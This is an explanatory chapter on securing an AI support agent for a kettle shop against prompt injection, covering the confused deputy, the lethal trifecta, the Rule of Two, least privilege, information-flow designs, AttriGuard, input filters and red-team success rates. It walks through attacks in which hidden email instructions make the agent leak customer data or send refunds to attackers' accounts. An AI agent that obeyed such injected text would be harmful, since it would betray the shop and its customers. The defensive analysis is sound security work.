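The harmful requests came from the user, and the pages contained no attempt to hijack the model, so these results don't measure prompt injection. If the third drop is real, it suggests that harmless pages can weaken a model's refusals simply by filling up its context, so reading tools would add risk even without an outside attacker. For the shop, the result matters most if an employee turns hostile or if the chat window goes on the public website.

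Newer models still don't refuse every malicious request when they work as agents. Anthropic reports that, given 112 malicious tasks to perform on a computer, Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, refused 85.71 per cent. A model can also resist planted text well but be worse at refusing hostile users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in the tests of coding and computer-use agents.

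## Tools that act with the user's authority

The shop's assistant can read customers' emails and draft replies, but an employee still has to send each reply and make each refund on the payment company's website. The developer now adds two tools so that the assistant can do both. `send_email` takes a recipient, a subject and a body, and sends the message from the support address. `issue_refund` takes an order number, an amount and a bank account, and pays that amount into the account.

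Adding the new tools doesn't change the ten-line loop. When the model's output calls one of them, the program contacts the mail server or the payment company with the shop's credentials, the passwords or secret keys that prove a request comes from the shop. The payment company never sees the context that led to the request, so it makes the payment once it has checked that the key is valid.

### The confused deputy

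A customer can't take money out of the shop's account, but the assistant can. If a customer's email gets the model to call `issue_refund`, the customer has used the shop's authority. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority misleads a program into using its authority on their behalf.

Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an accident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also specify a file to receive its debugging output. One user specified the computer's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the billing records were lost. The compiler used the same permission to write its own files and the files its users requested.

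`issue_refund` has the same flaw. The payment company receives the same request whether an employee asked for the refund or a line in an email prompted it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. Security teams therefore have to verify whom the agent is acting for. This is harder for an agent than for Hardy's compiler. The compiler received the file name as a separate argument, so the operating system could have checked it against the user's own permissions. The model generates its call from a single stream of text, and nothing records which sentence caused it.

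Hardy's remedy was to have whoever names a file also grant permission to write to it. In the shop, an employee's question about order 4417 would then come with permission to refund only that order.

### What a misdirected call can cost

How much harm a call can do depends partly on the credential behind it. A key that controls the whole payment account can do more than one that can only refund past orders. It also depends on the arguments the model may choose, and on whether anyone can undo the result. The developer controls all of these when writing the tool, so two tools that staff both call "the refund tool" can carry very different risks:

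| Version of the tool | Worst result of one misdirected call | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund(order, amount, account)` | The shop pays any sum to a stranger's account | Usually impossible once the stranger withdraws the money |
| `issue_refund(order)`, which repays the original card and takes the amount from the order | A real customer gets back what they paid, without being owed it | The shop asks for the money back |
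| `propose_refund(order)`, which adds a line to a list for staff | Staff see a false request | An employee deletes the line |

An attacker may be able to misuse an agent without making it call an unexpected tool. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, which make it call a tool the user's task doesn't need, from attacks on its data flow, which change the arguments of a call it was going to make anyway. If an employee asks for a refund on a customer's order and a line in the email changes the account number, the agent still calls the right tools. Removing the `account` argument can prevent this attack, but removing unneeded tools can't.

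Restricting an argument can also fail, for example with email. The developer might replace `send_email` with a tool that can only reply to the sender of the message it is answering. That stops an injected instruction from making the assistant email strangers. However, the sender is the likely attacker, and they would still receive a reply containing another customer's address. For the restriction to work, the developer must also limit what the assistant can read while it writes the reply.

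The invented scores from the earlier sections roughly illustrate the change. If `send_email` has damage potential 5 and the most permissive `issue_refund` has 10, both with effort 1 because anyone with the support address can try to influence them, the sum for methods rises from 5.75 to 20.75. Fixing the account and the amount lowers the refund tool's damage potential to 3 and the sum to 13.75, while still letting the assistant make refunds.

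### The lethal trifecta

Scoring tools one at a time misses the danger of certain combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model
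- the ability to communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal the data

In the shop, an attacker could steal customer data by sending the support address an email with a hidden instruction. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the model opens the attacker's email along with the rest. It then calls `read_email` to collect other customers' names and addresses, and `send_email` to pass them on. The theft would fail if the assistant couldn't see other customers' messages, never read strangers' text, or had no way to send data out.

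One tool can supply more than one of these capabilities. `read_email` gives access to private data and untrusted content, because the inbox contains both. Willison describes an MCP server for GitHub that supplied all three. It could read public issue reports that anyone can file, read private projects, and publish proposed changes containing the private data.

The trifecta also shows that the shop's assistant was vulnerable before it had `send_email`. The previous version had `read_email` and `read_page`, and Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click as a possible way to send data out. By that standard, adding `read_page`, which looked harmless, completed the trifecta, and `send_email` only added a second way to send data out.

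Such attacks have worked on many commercial products. Willison lists reports about ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and others between April 2023 and February 2025, followed by three more within a few weeks of mid-2025. One of those three concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to He and colleagues, an injection sent by email could extract sensitive information without the user clicking anything. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. This suggests that blocking such routes is easier than teaching the model to recognise hostile text. A vendor can do this within its own product, but not for a customer who connects tools from several suppliers.

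### The Agents Rule of Two

Refund fraud doesn't fit the trifecta well, since a thief who gets the assistant to pay out money need not steal any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's idea and on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser, covers more kinds of harm. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

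- **A:** it "can process untrustworthy inputs"
- **B:** it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- **C:** it "can change state or communicate externally"

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, the agent must not run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation. Meta says the purpose is to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, which is narrower than preventing every harmful result.

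The shop's assistant has all three properties. It reads strangers' emails, it can see private messages and reach the payment system, and it can send email and move money. The developer therefore has to remove one property or supervise the agent.

Meta's example is an email assistant much like the shop's. Such an assistant could lose the first property by reading only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. This works for a personal inbox, but a support inbox has to accept messages from strangers. The shop could instead remove the assistant's access to sensitive systems and private data. The assistant would then answer general questions about kettles without seeing order records or other customers' messages, and would have to leave refunds to staff.

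The shop would lose the least by giving up the third property. The assistant would draft replies and propose refunds, and an employee would approve them. `read_page` would have to change too, because requesting a page is a form of external communication. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones the agent has constructed. Under that restriction, the shop's assistant could not have opened the descaling guide a customer mentioned in her email and would have had to explain the leak from the manual alone.

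Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the chain from hostile input to sensitive access to outside effect. For example, the assistant could read web pages first, then lose its web and email tools for the rest of the session before it opens any order records. Text from the pages would still be in its context and could still distort the answer, but the assistant would have no way to send the records out.

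### What the two rules miss and what they cost

Both rules consist of yes-or-no questions, so they don't measure how much harm an agent could do. An assistant that can refund £5 a day has the same properties as one that can empty the shop's account. The rules also don't take into account whose data the agent can see. Suppose the assistant could read only the messages and orders of the customer it is answering. It would still have the full trifecta of private data, untrusted text and a way to send email, but an injected instruction in that customer's message could only obtain information the customer already had.

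In other cases, two properties are enough to cause harm. An assistant that reads strangers' email and can write to anyone could send fraudulent messages from the shop's address, even without access to customer records. An assistant that has private data but can't act could still give an employee bad advice. Meta lists spam, the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation in its answers among the problems the rule doesn't solve, and calls the rule a supplement to ordinary security principles.

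The loss of usefulness may be the more serious objection. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts agents. Much office work consists of reading customers' emails or suppliers' documents, which count as untrusted, checking them against invoices or customer records, which count as private, and sending a reply. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses, such as background tasks where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective, will be hard to fit within its rule.

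The rules are most useful as a quick warning, especially for people who connect other companies' tools and can't change them. Willison tells these users to avoid the combination entirely, but developers who write their own tools have more fine-grained options.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. The shop's assistant would get a mail credential that can open one customer's conversation at a time, and a payment credential that can refund an existing order to its original card but can't create new payments. The program knows which message the employee selected, so it would issue a short-lived credential for that customer and order. This applies Hardy's remedy because the permission comes with the employee's request and an email can't expand it.

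The tool or the service behind it has to enforce the limit. If the developer only writes "refund only the order in question" in the instructions, the model may follow the rule nearly always, but an attacker can search for the exceptions. If the payment company rejects any other order number, the refund fails however persuasive the attacker's email was.

Another way to limit an agent is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files, accounts and the network. Meta suggests one for a web research agent, whose browser starts without saved logins so that a hostile page can't use the agent to act in the user's accounts. The shop could run `read_page` in a similar sandbox with little downside. A sandbox is less help with `issue_refund`, because the assistant needs access to the payment company and a fraudulent refund would go through the same connection as a legitimate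 one.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of its internal AI tools in the attack. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's report of 3 November. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and transfer its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work the engineer and their colleagues did. In September, a second engineer attended interviews for a fake job and downloaded a test assignment containing malicious software onto a work computer.

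On 20 October, the attacker used the second engineer's computer to access the internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of the wallet engineer and a third colleague. The wallet engineer's computer held a token that let its holder deploy new programs on Binance's systems. On 29 October, the attacker used credentials stolen from the third colleague's computer to start such a program, which triggered the theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

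Both accounts establish that someone who controlled one employee's computer could use the AI tool as part of an attack on two others, but neither explains what the attacker had the tool do or mentions prompt injection. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, called the victim's own AI tool the only new element. Every other step relied on familiar methods, including what he described as an over-broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model". Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

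The theft itself resembles a confused deputy. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the attack, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. Its initial finding was that the attacker had reached a service that could submit withdrawals and used it to make them. A deployment token with narrower permissions might have stopped the attack at that point, whatever the AI tool had done nine days earlier.

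The transfers were hard to undo. AsiaOne reports that the first wave moved 233.46 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this didn't stop every transfer, and it had to devise new procedures for revoking authorisations while the attack continued. It froze assets worth about $2.85 billion, less than half the total. A kettle shop could prepare for a much smaller version of this problem by checking in advance how to cancel the assistant's payment key and how quickly the payment company would act.

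### Human approval

An employee who reviews each refund before the program makes it can use knowledge that isn't available to the tool or the payment company. They may remember the customer, or wonder why someone who bought one kettle wants £500 back. Human approval also works with any tool, which may explain why Meta's rule relies on it whenever a task needs all three properties.

Approval works only if employees read what they approve. Meta says a design that satisfies its rule can still fail, for example through a user "blindly confirming" a warning. The risk grows with the number of requests. Suppose the assistant asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in 3,000 is hostile. The employee would see a hostile request about once in 50 working days. Someone who clicked "approve" without reading would be right 2,999 times out of 3,000, so they would learn little from their daily work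 about the need to look closely.

Even a careful reviewer offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If the reviewer catches each hostile request independently with probability *q*, the probability that at least one of *n* requests gets through is 1 − *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.95 and *n* = 20, that is 64 per cent. A reviewer who caught two or three would probably become suspicious of the rest, so the formula overstates the risk from a clumsy attacker. It is more accurate for one who spreads the attempts over months and sends them from different addresses.

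The approval screen should show the order number, amount and account that the program is about to send, and the employee should not have to rely on the model's explanation of why the refund is due. He et al. warn that an agent under an attacker's influence can produce a plausible justification for a malicious action.

Developers can reduce the number of approval requests by requiring approval only for unusual or expensive actions. The shop might let the assistant make refunds below £50 without approval. An attacker would then ask for £49 several times, so the shop also needs a daily limit. If the payment service stops automatic refunds at £200 a day, the shop can't lose more than that per day this way, however well the attacker understands the model.

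Professional tools also face pressure to make fewer permission requests. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, which spares them most of these requests. People who use an agent for hours want it to keep working, so a defence that depends on interrupting them will tend to be used less.

### Following data with labels

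Employees would have fewer requests to approve if the program could determine that an action was safe. Information-flow control attempts this by attaching labels to data and checking them before the program acts. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. The labels stay with the data when the program copies or combines it.

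Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the value *x* is trusted and 0 if it isn't, and let *R*(*x*) be the set of people allowed to read it. For a value *z* made from *x* and *y*, the usual rules are

*I*(*z*) = min(*I*(*x*), *I*(*y*)) and *R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Combined data is trusted only if every part is trusted, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply using a message from Alice and another from Ben. Alice and the staff may read the first, and Ben and the staff may read the second. Only the staff may read both, so the program won't send the draft to Alice or Ben. This check works without detecting an attack or interpreting the draft.

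Once an untrusted email enters the model's context, anything the model produces afterwards may depend on that email, so the rules label every later output untrusted. A policy against issuing refunds based on untrusted data would then block all refunds after the first such email, including the ones an employee had asked for. Two designs from 2025 address this problem by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses the actions.

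CaMeL, from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, makes its plan before any outside data arrives. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer the latest message about a leaking K2 with what the manual says about seals. A planning model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails, and writes a short program:

```
message = read_email("latest about a leaking K2")
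advice  = lookup_manual("K2 leaking seal")
reply   = ask_reader("Answer the customer using the advice",
                     message, advice)
send_email(to = message.sender,
           subject = "Your K2 kettle",
           body = reply)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs this program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it in `message`, with labels for where it came from and who may read it. It does the same with the manual's paragraph. For the third line, it calls a separate reader model that has no tools. This model takes the email and the paragraph and returns the text of a reply, which the interpreter labels according to both sources. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks that the recipient may read everything that went into the reply. The customer wrote the original email and the manual isn't secret, so the interpreter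 sends the reply.

If the customer's message contains an instruction to pay £500 into some account, the reader model may well try to follow it. But the reader can't call `issue_refund`, and the plan doesn't call it either. The reader also can't reveal other customers' messages, because the interpreter never gave it any. The attacker can still influence the wording of the reply, which might promise a refund the shop doesn't owe.

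This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker phrases the instruction, but the planner has to choose its actions before anyone reads the email. "Deal with the latest message" could call for advice, a new seal or a refund, and a planner that can't see the message can't choose between them. He et al. call this "static, blind decision-making". In their tests, no attack from a fixed set succeeded against CaMeL, but it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks by about 20 per cent and used about five times as many tokens as an agent with no defence. He et al. were presenting a rival system, although the design would lead anyone to expect these drawbacks.

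Microsoft's FIDES keeps the step-by-step loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a planner with a memory that maps variable names to labelled data. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, the program stores it as a variable and gives the planner only the name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so the context stays trusted and the agent can still issue a refund the employee asked for. To protect confidentiality, FIDES relies on policies that check each action rather than on hiding data in this way.

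The main practical difference is that CaMeL settles the plan in advance, while the planner in FIDES can choose its next call after each result, using whatever trusted information it has gained. Both lose their protection if an untrusted email can freely determine what happens next. A developer can, however, let a narrow answer through, such as "yes" or "no" to whether the customer reports a cracked kettle. A dishonest customer can still make the answer "yes", but can't use it to name a bank account or ask for somebody else's order.

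Both designs also need correct labels and policies. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* tests its design on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents make reservations, send messages and carry out financial transactions while attackers plant instructions in the data. AgentDojo has no explicit labels, so the Microsoft researchers had to infer suitable ones from the tasks. The shop's developer would have to do the same with less guidance. For example, customers type their own delivery notes into the order database, which the developer could overlook because the database seems trustworthy. If the developer labels those notes as trusted, the program will let an attacker's text through even though it enforces its policy correctly.

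### Testing what caused an action

AttriGuard lets the agent read the email, then checks whether the email caused the action. It is based on the idea that the user's request supplies the reason for a legitimate tool call, while outside text mostly supplies facts and details. In an injection attack, the outside text has to supply the reason as well. If the program weakens the text's power to direct the agent, the agent should still make most of the legitimate calls but stop making the injected ones.

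Suppose the employee asks for a reply about the leaking K2, and the agent opens the email and then proposes a £500 refund. AttriGuard pauses the call and runs the same step again with an altered email. In the earlier notation, the first run's input was *s* ∥ *u* ∥ *a* ∥ *r*, and the second run's is *s* ∥ *u* ∥ *a* ∥ *g*(*r*), where *g* rewrites the tool results to keep their facts but remove their influence over what the agent does. If the second run proposes no similar refund, AttriGuard blocks the original one.

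Two runs of the same model can differ even without an attack, so AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions *a* fixed in the second run to stop small differences from building up over several steps. It also produces several versions of *g*(*r*), from lightly to heavily altered, because light changes may leave a subtle instruction intact and heavy ones may remove facts the task needs. It then compares the meaning of the two calls, so that a reply with slightly different wording passes but a refund to a different account doesn't.

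He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four language models on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, alongside 13 other defences. Against fixed attacks, only AttriGuard and CaMeL stopped everything:

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Loss of ordinary task completion | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0% | about 3% | about 2 times |
| CaMeL | 0% | about 20% | about 5 times |

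AttriGuard was then given a much harder test, in which an adaptive attacker knew the defence and the user's task, watched the agent's inputs and outputs, and used an automated search to improve the attack over many attempts. With Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model, 6.6 per cent of these attacks succeeded. In the same kind of test, defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed 29.5 to 82.0 per cent of the time.

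The researchers consider such an all-knowing attacker unlikely in the real world. They also say AttriGuard is not provably robust, because outside text still reaches the model while it plans. AttriGuard is attractive for replies to customers, where a mistake does little harm, because it reduces task completion only slightly. For a tool that can pay money to any account, a 6.6 per cent attack success rate would be alarming, and the developer would do better to restrict the tool first.

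AttriGuard also excludes cases where the user has authorised untrusted content to determine the very action the attacker wants. The paper's example is an instruction to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. This exclusion matters a great deal for a support inbox, because if the shop's owner tells the assistant to refund whoever asks, a thief can get a refund by asking. AttriGuard still covers partial delegation. When a user tells the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page may legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but AttriGuard should stop the page from redirecting it to Carol.

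A sensible refund policy is closer to the Alice-and-Bob case. The owner might tell the assistant to refund customers whose kettle arrived cracked. The assistant would then use a customer's email to determine whether a refund is due, but not which account receives it. AttriGuard could flag a changed account number, but it would have no basis for flagging a false claim about a crack, so the shop would have to ask for a photograph.

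## What an input filter sees, misses and adds

The defences described so far limit what the assistant can do after it has read a hostile email. The shop's developer also adds an input filter to catch such emails before the model acts on them. The filter inspects text and blocks or alters anything it classifies as malicious. It is easy to install, adding only a line or two to the agent loop, and the tools keep all their abilities.

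### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest filter is a pattern rule, which checks whether a message contains something specific, such as a listed phrase, invisible characters or a link to an unknown site. It runs almost instantly, and the developer can read it and predict what it will do. But it catches only what its author thought of, so an attacker may get past it by rewording the message or writing in another language.

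A trained classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the agent's own, that has learned from examples of hostile and harmless text. It gives each text *x* a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the program raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. According to Anthropic's announcement of new safeguards for its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, such classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the context for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive page elements.

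The developer can also use a second language model to judge whether the email tries to direct the assistant. This judge can consider what the email means and recognize, for instance, that a customer has no reason to ask for other people's addresses, but it is slower and costs more. It also receives its instructions and the email as one stream of text, so David C's argument about the agent's model applies to the judge as well.

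Sometimes a filter can't identify an attack from the text alone. A customer whose card has expired and a thief could both write "Please refund order 4417 to the account below". The descaling guide that recommended vinegar contained no instructions to the assistant, so a filter that looks for injections should let it through.

The developer must also decide what happens when the filter raises an alarm. The program can discard the text, hold it for an employee, or pass it to the model with a warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes classifiers that alert the model so that it can take the warning into account. Such a warning is more text in the context, and the model may still follow the attacker's instruction even though the filter detected the attack.

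### Where the filter sits

A good filter in the wrong place is useless against some attacks. The loop below has three places for one:

```
context = developer_instructions + tool_descriptions
          + screen_request(user_message)
repeat up to 20 times:
    output = call_model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user
        stop
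    call = screen_action(output.tool_call)
    result = screen_result(run_tool(call))
    context = context + result
report failure to the user
```

Suppose the developer installs only `screen_request`, a natural choice for anyone used to chatbots. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a model without memory or tools takes one input and returns one output, so filtering those two covers it. In the shop, an employee types "Draft a reply to the latest message about a leaking K2". The filter correctly passes this request, which contains nothing harmful. The model then calls `read_email`, and the program fetches a message containing a hidden instruction and appends it to the context. `screen_request` doesn't check this message, because it ran before the program fetched it and doesn't run again.

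A better classifier in the same place wouldn't help. The employee's request *u* is the same whether or not an attacker has written to the shop, so

P(alarm on *u* | attack) = P(alarm on *u* | no attack).

The filter's catch rate equals its false alarm rate, so an alarm carries no information about the attack. Chu gives a general version of this result, in which a control at one layer of an agent has zero power to detect an attack localised at another. The result covers only localised attacks. A hostile email that leads to a refund leaves evidence in both the tool result and the proposed payment, so `screen_result` and `screen_action` each have a chance to catch it.

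| Filter | What it inspects | What never passes through it |
|---|---|---|
| `screen_request` | The employee's question, including any pasted text | Emails, web pages and tool descriptions |
| `screen_result` | Emails, web pages and other tool results | Pasted text and tool descriptions |
| `screen_action` | The recipient, amount and wording of a proposed call | The final answer on the employee's screen |
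| A filter on memory writes | Notes the assistant saves for later sessions | Attacks that don't use memory |

Neither filter on incoming text checks the courier's description of `track_parcel`, because the description enters the context before the loop starts and isn't the result of a tool call. The developer would have to screen it separately each time the assistant connects to the courier's server.

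A correctly placed filter on outgoing actions can still miss a theft if it checks only the destination. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that researchers at PromptArmor had used a planted file to make Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, send out confidential files. Cowork ran in a sandbox with a list of permitted destinations, but the list included Anthropic's own service, and the files were sent there. Because the agent's ordinary traffic also went to that service, the destination alone couldn't reveal the theft.

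### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose `screen_result` inspects 100,000 emails, 100 of which are malicious. It catches 95 per cent of the malicious ones and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore raises 95 true alarms, misses 5 malicious emails and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless ones. Most of its alarms are false, even though it classifies about 99 per cent of emails correctly.

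Let *b* be the share of emails that are malicious, *t* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(malicious | alarm) = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 95 / 1,094 ≈ 8.7%.

This figure depends heavily on *b*, which the shop doesn't know. The table keeps the same filter and changes only the number of attacks.

| Malicious emails in 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are real |
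|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 5 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9% |

Whether 999 false alarms are a problem depends on how fast they arrive and what the program does with them. If the shop receives 200 emails a day, 100,000 emails take 500 days to arrive, and the filter raises about two false alarms a day. An employee could check those in a few minutes. About one alarm in 12 would be real, compared with one email in 1,000, so checking the alarms is a much better use of the employee's time than checking the whole inbox. If the program discarded the flagged emails, about two customers a day would never get an answer. At the same 1 per cent rate, an agent that reads several thousand web pages an hour would trigger dozens of false alarms an hour.

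When attacks are rare, reducing *f* increases the share of alarms that are real far more than raising *t* does. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that updated browser safeguards had a false positive rate 15 times lower in production than the previous ones. The same reduction in the shop's filter would cut false alarms from 999 to 67, and 59 per cent of alarms would be real.

The updated safeguards also let slightly more attacks through. Anthropic's reported percentages imply that, out of 389 test environments, the number an attacker could breach rose from one to three for Opus 4.6, from four to six for Opus 4.5 and from six to eight for Sonnet 4.5. Chance could explain such small differences, though all three are in the direction expected from a less sensitive filter. Most developers would probably accept this increase in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

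### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The system card for Opus 4.6 has figures that can test this formula. Gray Swan's Shade attacked the model while it operated a computer through a graphical interface, with extended thinking on, so it wrote out its reasoning before acting.

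| Safeguards | Measured success, 1 attempt | Measured success, 200 attempts | Formula for 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| On | 9.7% | 57.1% | over 99.9% |

With *p* = 0.178, the formula reaches 78.6 per cent after about eight attempts and is almost 100 per cent long before the 200th. The measured rates are far lower because the attempts weren't independent draws with a single *p*. Some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

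A simple model reproduces the result. The two measured rates for 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later versions of this test. If the attack never works in 3 of the 14 scenarios and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2265 in the other 11, the average success rate per attempt is 17.8 per cent. After 200 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in all 11 and failed in the other 3, which gives 78.6 per cent. Whenever *p* varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average *p* overstates the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually breaches.

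Attempts within a scenario also depend on each other. An attack that failed once will often fail again if the attacker sends it unchanged, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first. Repeating and learning have opposite effects on later attempts, so correcting the formula would require knowing how the attacker works.

The shop runs one assistant, and its owner doesn't know whether it resembles the 3 scenarios or the 11. In the simple model, ten emails would achieve nothing in the first case and would succeed 92 per cent of the time in the second, so the average of 17.8 per cent describes neither. The filter's benefit is also uneven. With safeguards on, Shade failed in three more scenarios within 200 attempts, but the 8 it still breached account for the whole 9.7 per cent average, at about 17 per cent each. If the shop's assistant resembled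 one of those 8, ten emails would still succeed 84 per cent of the time.

### Safeguards off and on

Results since then are much better, at least in the browser. In early figures that Anthropic published with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, better safeguards made a large difference. An attacker had 100 attempts in each browser environment. The success rate was 8.0 per cent for the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8, 10.8 and 1.9 per cent. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and the system's response to an alarm, so the figures don't separate the two effects. It said that even a 1 per cent rate was a meaningful risk.

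The 2026 system cards compare models alone with models in "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes, which check tool results for injected instructions, with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. Professional testers wrote the attacks, with ten attempts allowed per environment.

| Model | Test | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Environments breached, off | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Environments breached, auto mode |
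|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Successful attempts are concentrated in a few environments here too. For Opus 5 in July, ten independent attempts per environment would be expected to breach 31 per cent of environments, but the testers breached 8.5 per cent. About 48 successful attempts fell in 11 environments.

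The zeros are impressive, but they can't be attributed to the input filter alone, because auto mode also blocks outgoing actions. If the 110 environments were a random sample of some larger set, zero breaches would still be compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 2.7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That limit holds only for attacks of the same kind. Anthropic notes that the September attacks came from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had tailored them to the newer models.

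Tests on coding tasks isolate the input filter, since they switch only the probes on and off. The September system card gives these results for the stronger version of Shade, with thinking enabled and 200 attempts in each of the 40 scenarios:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, probes off | Attempts that succeeded, probes on | Scenarios breached, off | Scenarios breached, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
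| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 | 35 |

The probes reduced successful attempts against Opus 5 by four fifths, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in every scenario. The probes therefore protect much better against someone who can send one email than against someone who can send 200.

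The reduction also varied, from 80 per cent for Opus 5 to 19 per cent for Sonnet 5, which suggests that the probes don't catch the same share of attacks on every model. Attacks subtle enough to work on Sonnet 5, the most resistant model in this test, may be harder for the probes to recognise, or the probes may work differently with each model. A developer therefore can't use a filter's catch rate on one system to estimate how much it would reduce another model's failure rate.

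In the graphical interface, the probes made no measurable difference to the two most resistant models. In the 14 scenarios in September, the attack success rate was 0.18 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.07 per cent for Fable 5.1, with or without the probes.

Nearly all these figures come from one company's tests of its own products. According to VentureBeat, neither OpenAI's document on GPT-5.2 nor Google's on Gemini 3 compared results with safeguards on and off, so in February there was no equivalent evidence for those models.

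### New parts that can fail

A filter also adds to the system. `screen_result` is a new method that handles text from anyone on the internet, so it raises the sum for methods in the shop assistant's invented scores from 13.75 to 14.75. If another company runs the filter, the connection adds a channel, and that company receives every customer's email. Manadhata and Wing's theorem doesn't settle whether the assistant is now more exposed, because it applies to changes that only add possible sequences of events, and a filter also removes some. The benefit of removing them can't be measured their way, because their measure assumes that every method has an exploitable flaw.

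A filter has to process hostile text to recognise it. A pattern rule can do little harm, but a language model acting as judge could follow an instruction in the email and declare it safe. The damage is limited if the judge has no tools and can return only "allow" or "block". If the judge writes an explanation that the program appends to the context, the attacker has a new way to get text to the assistant.

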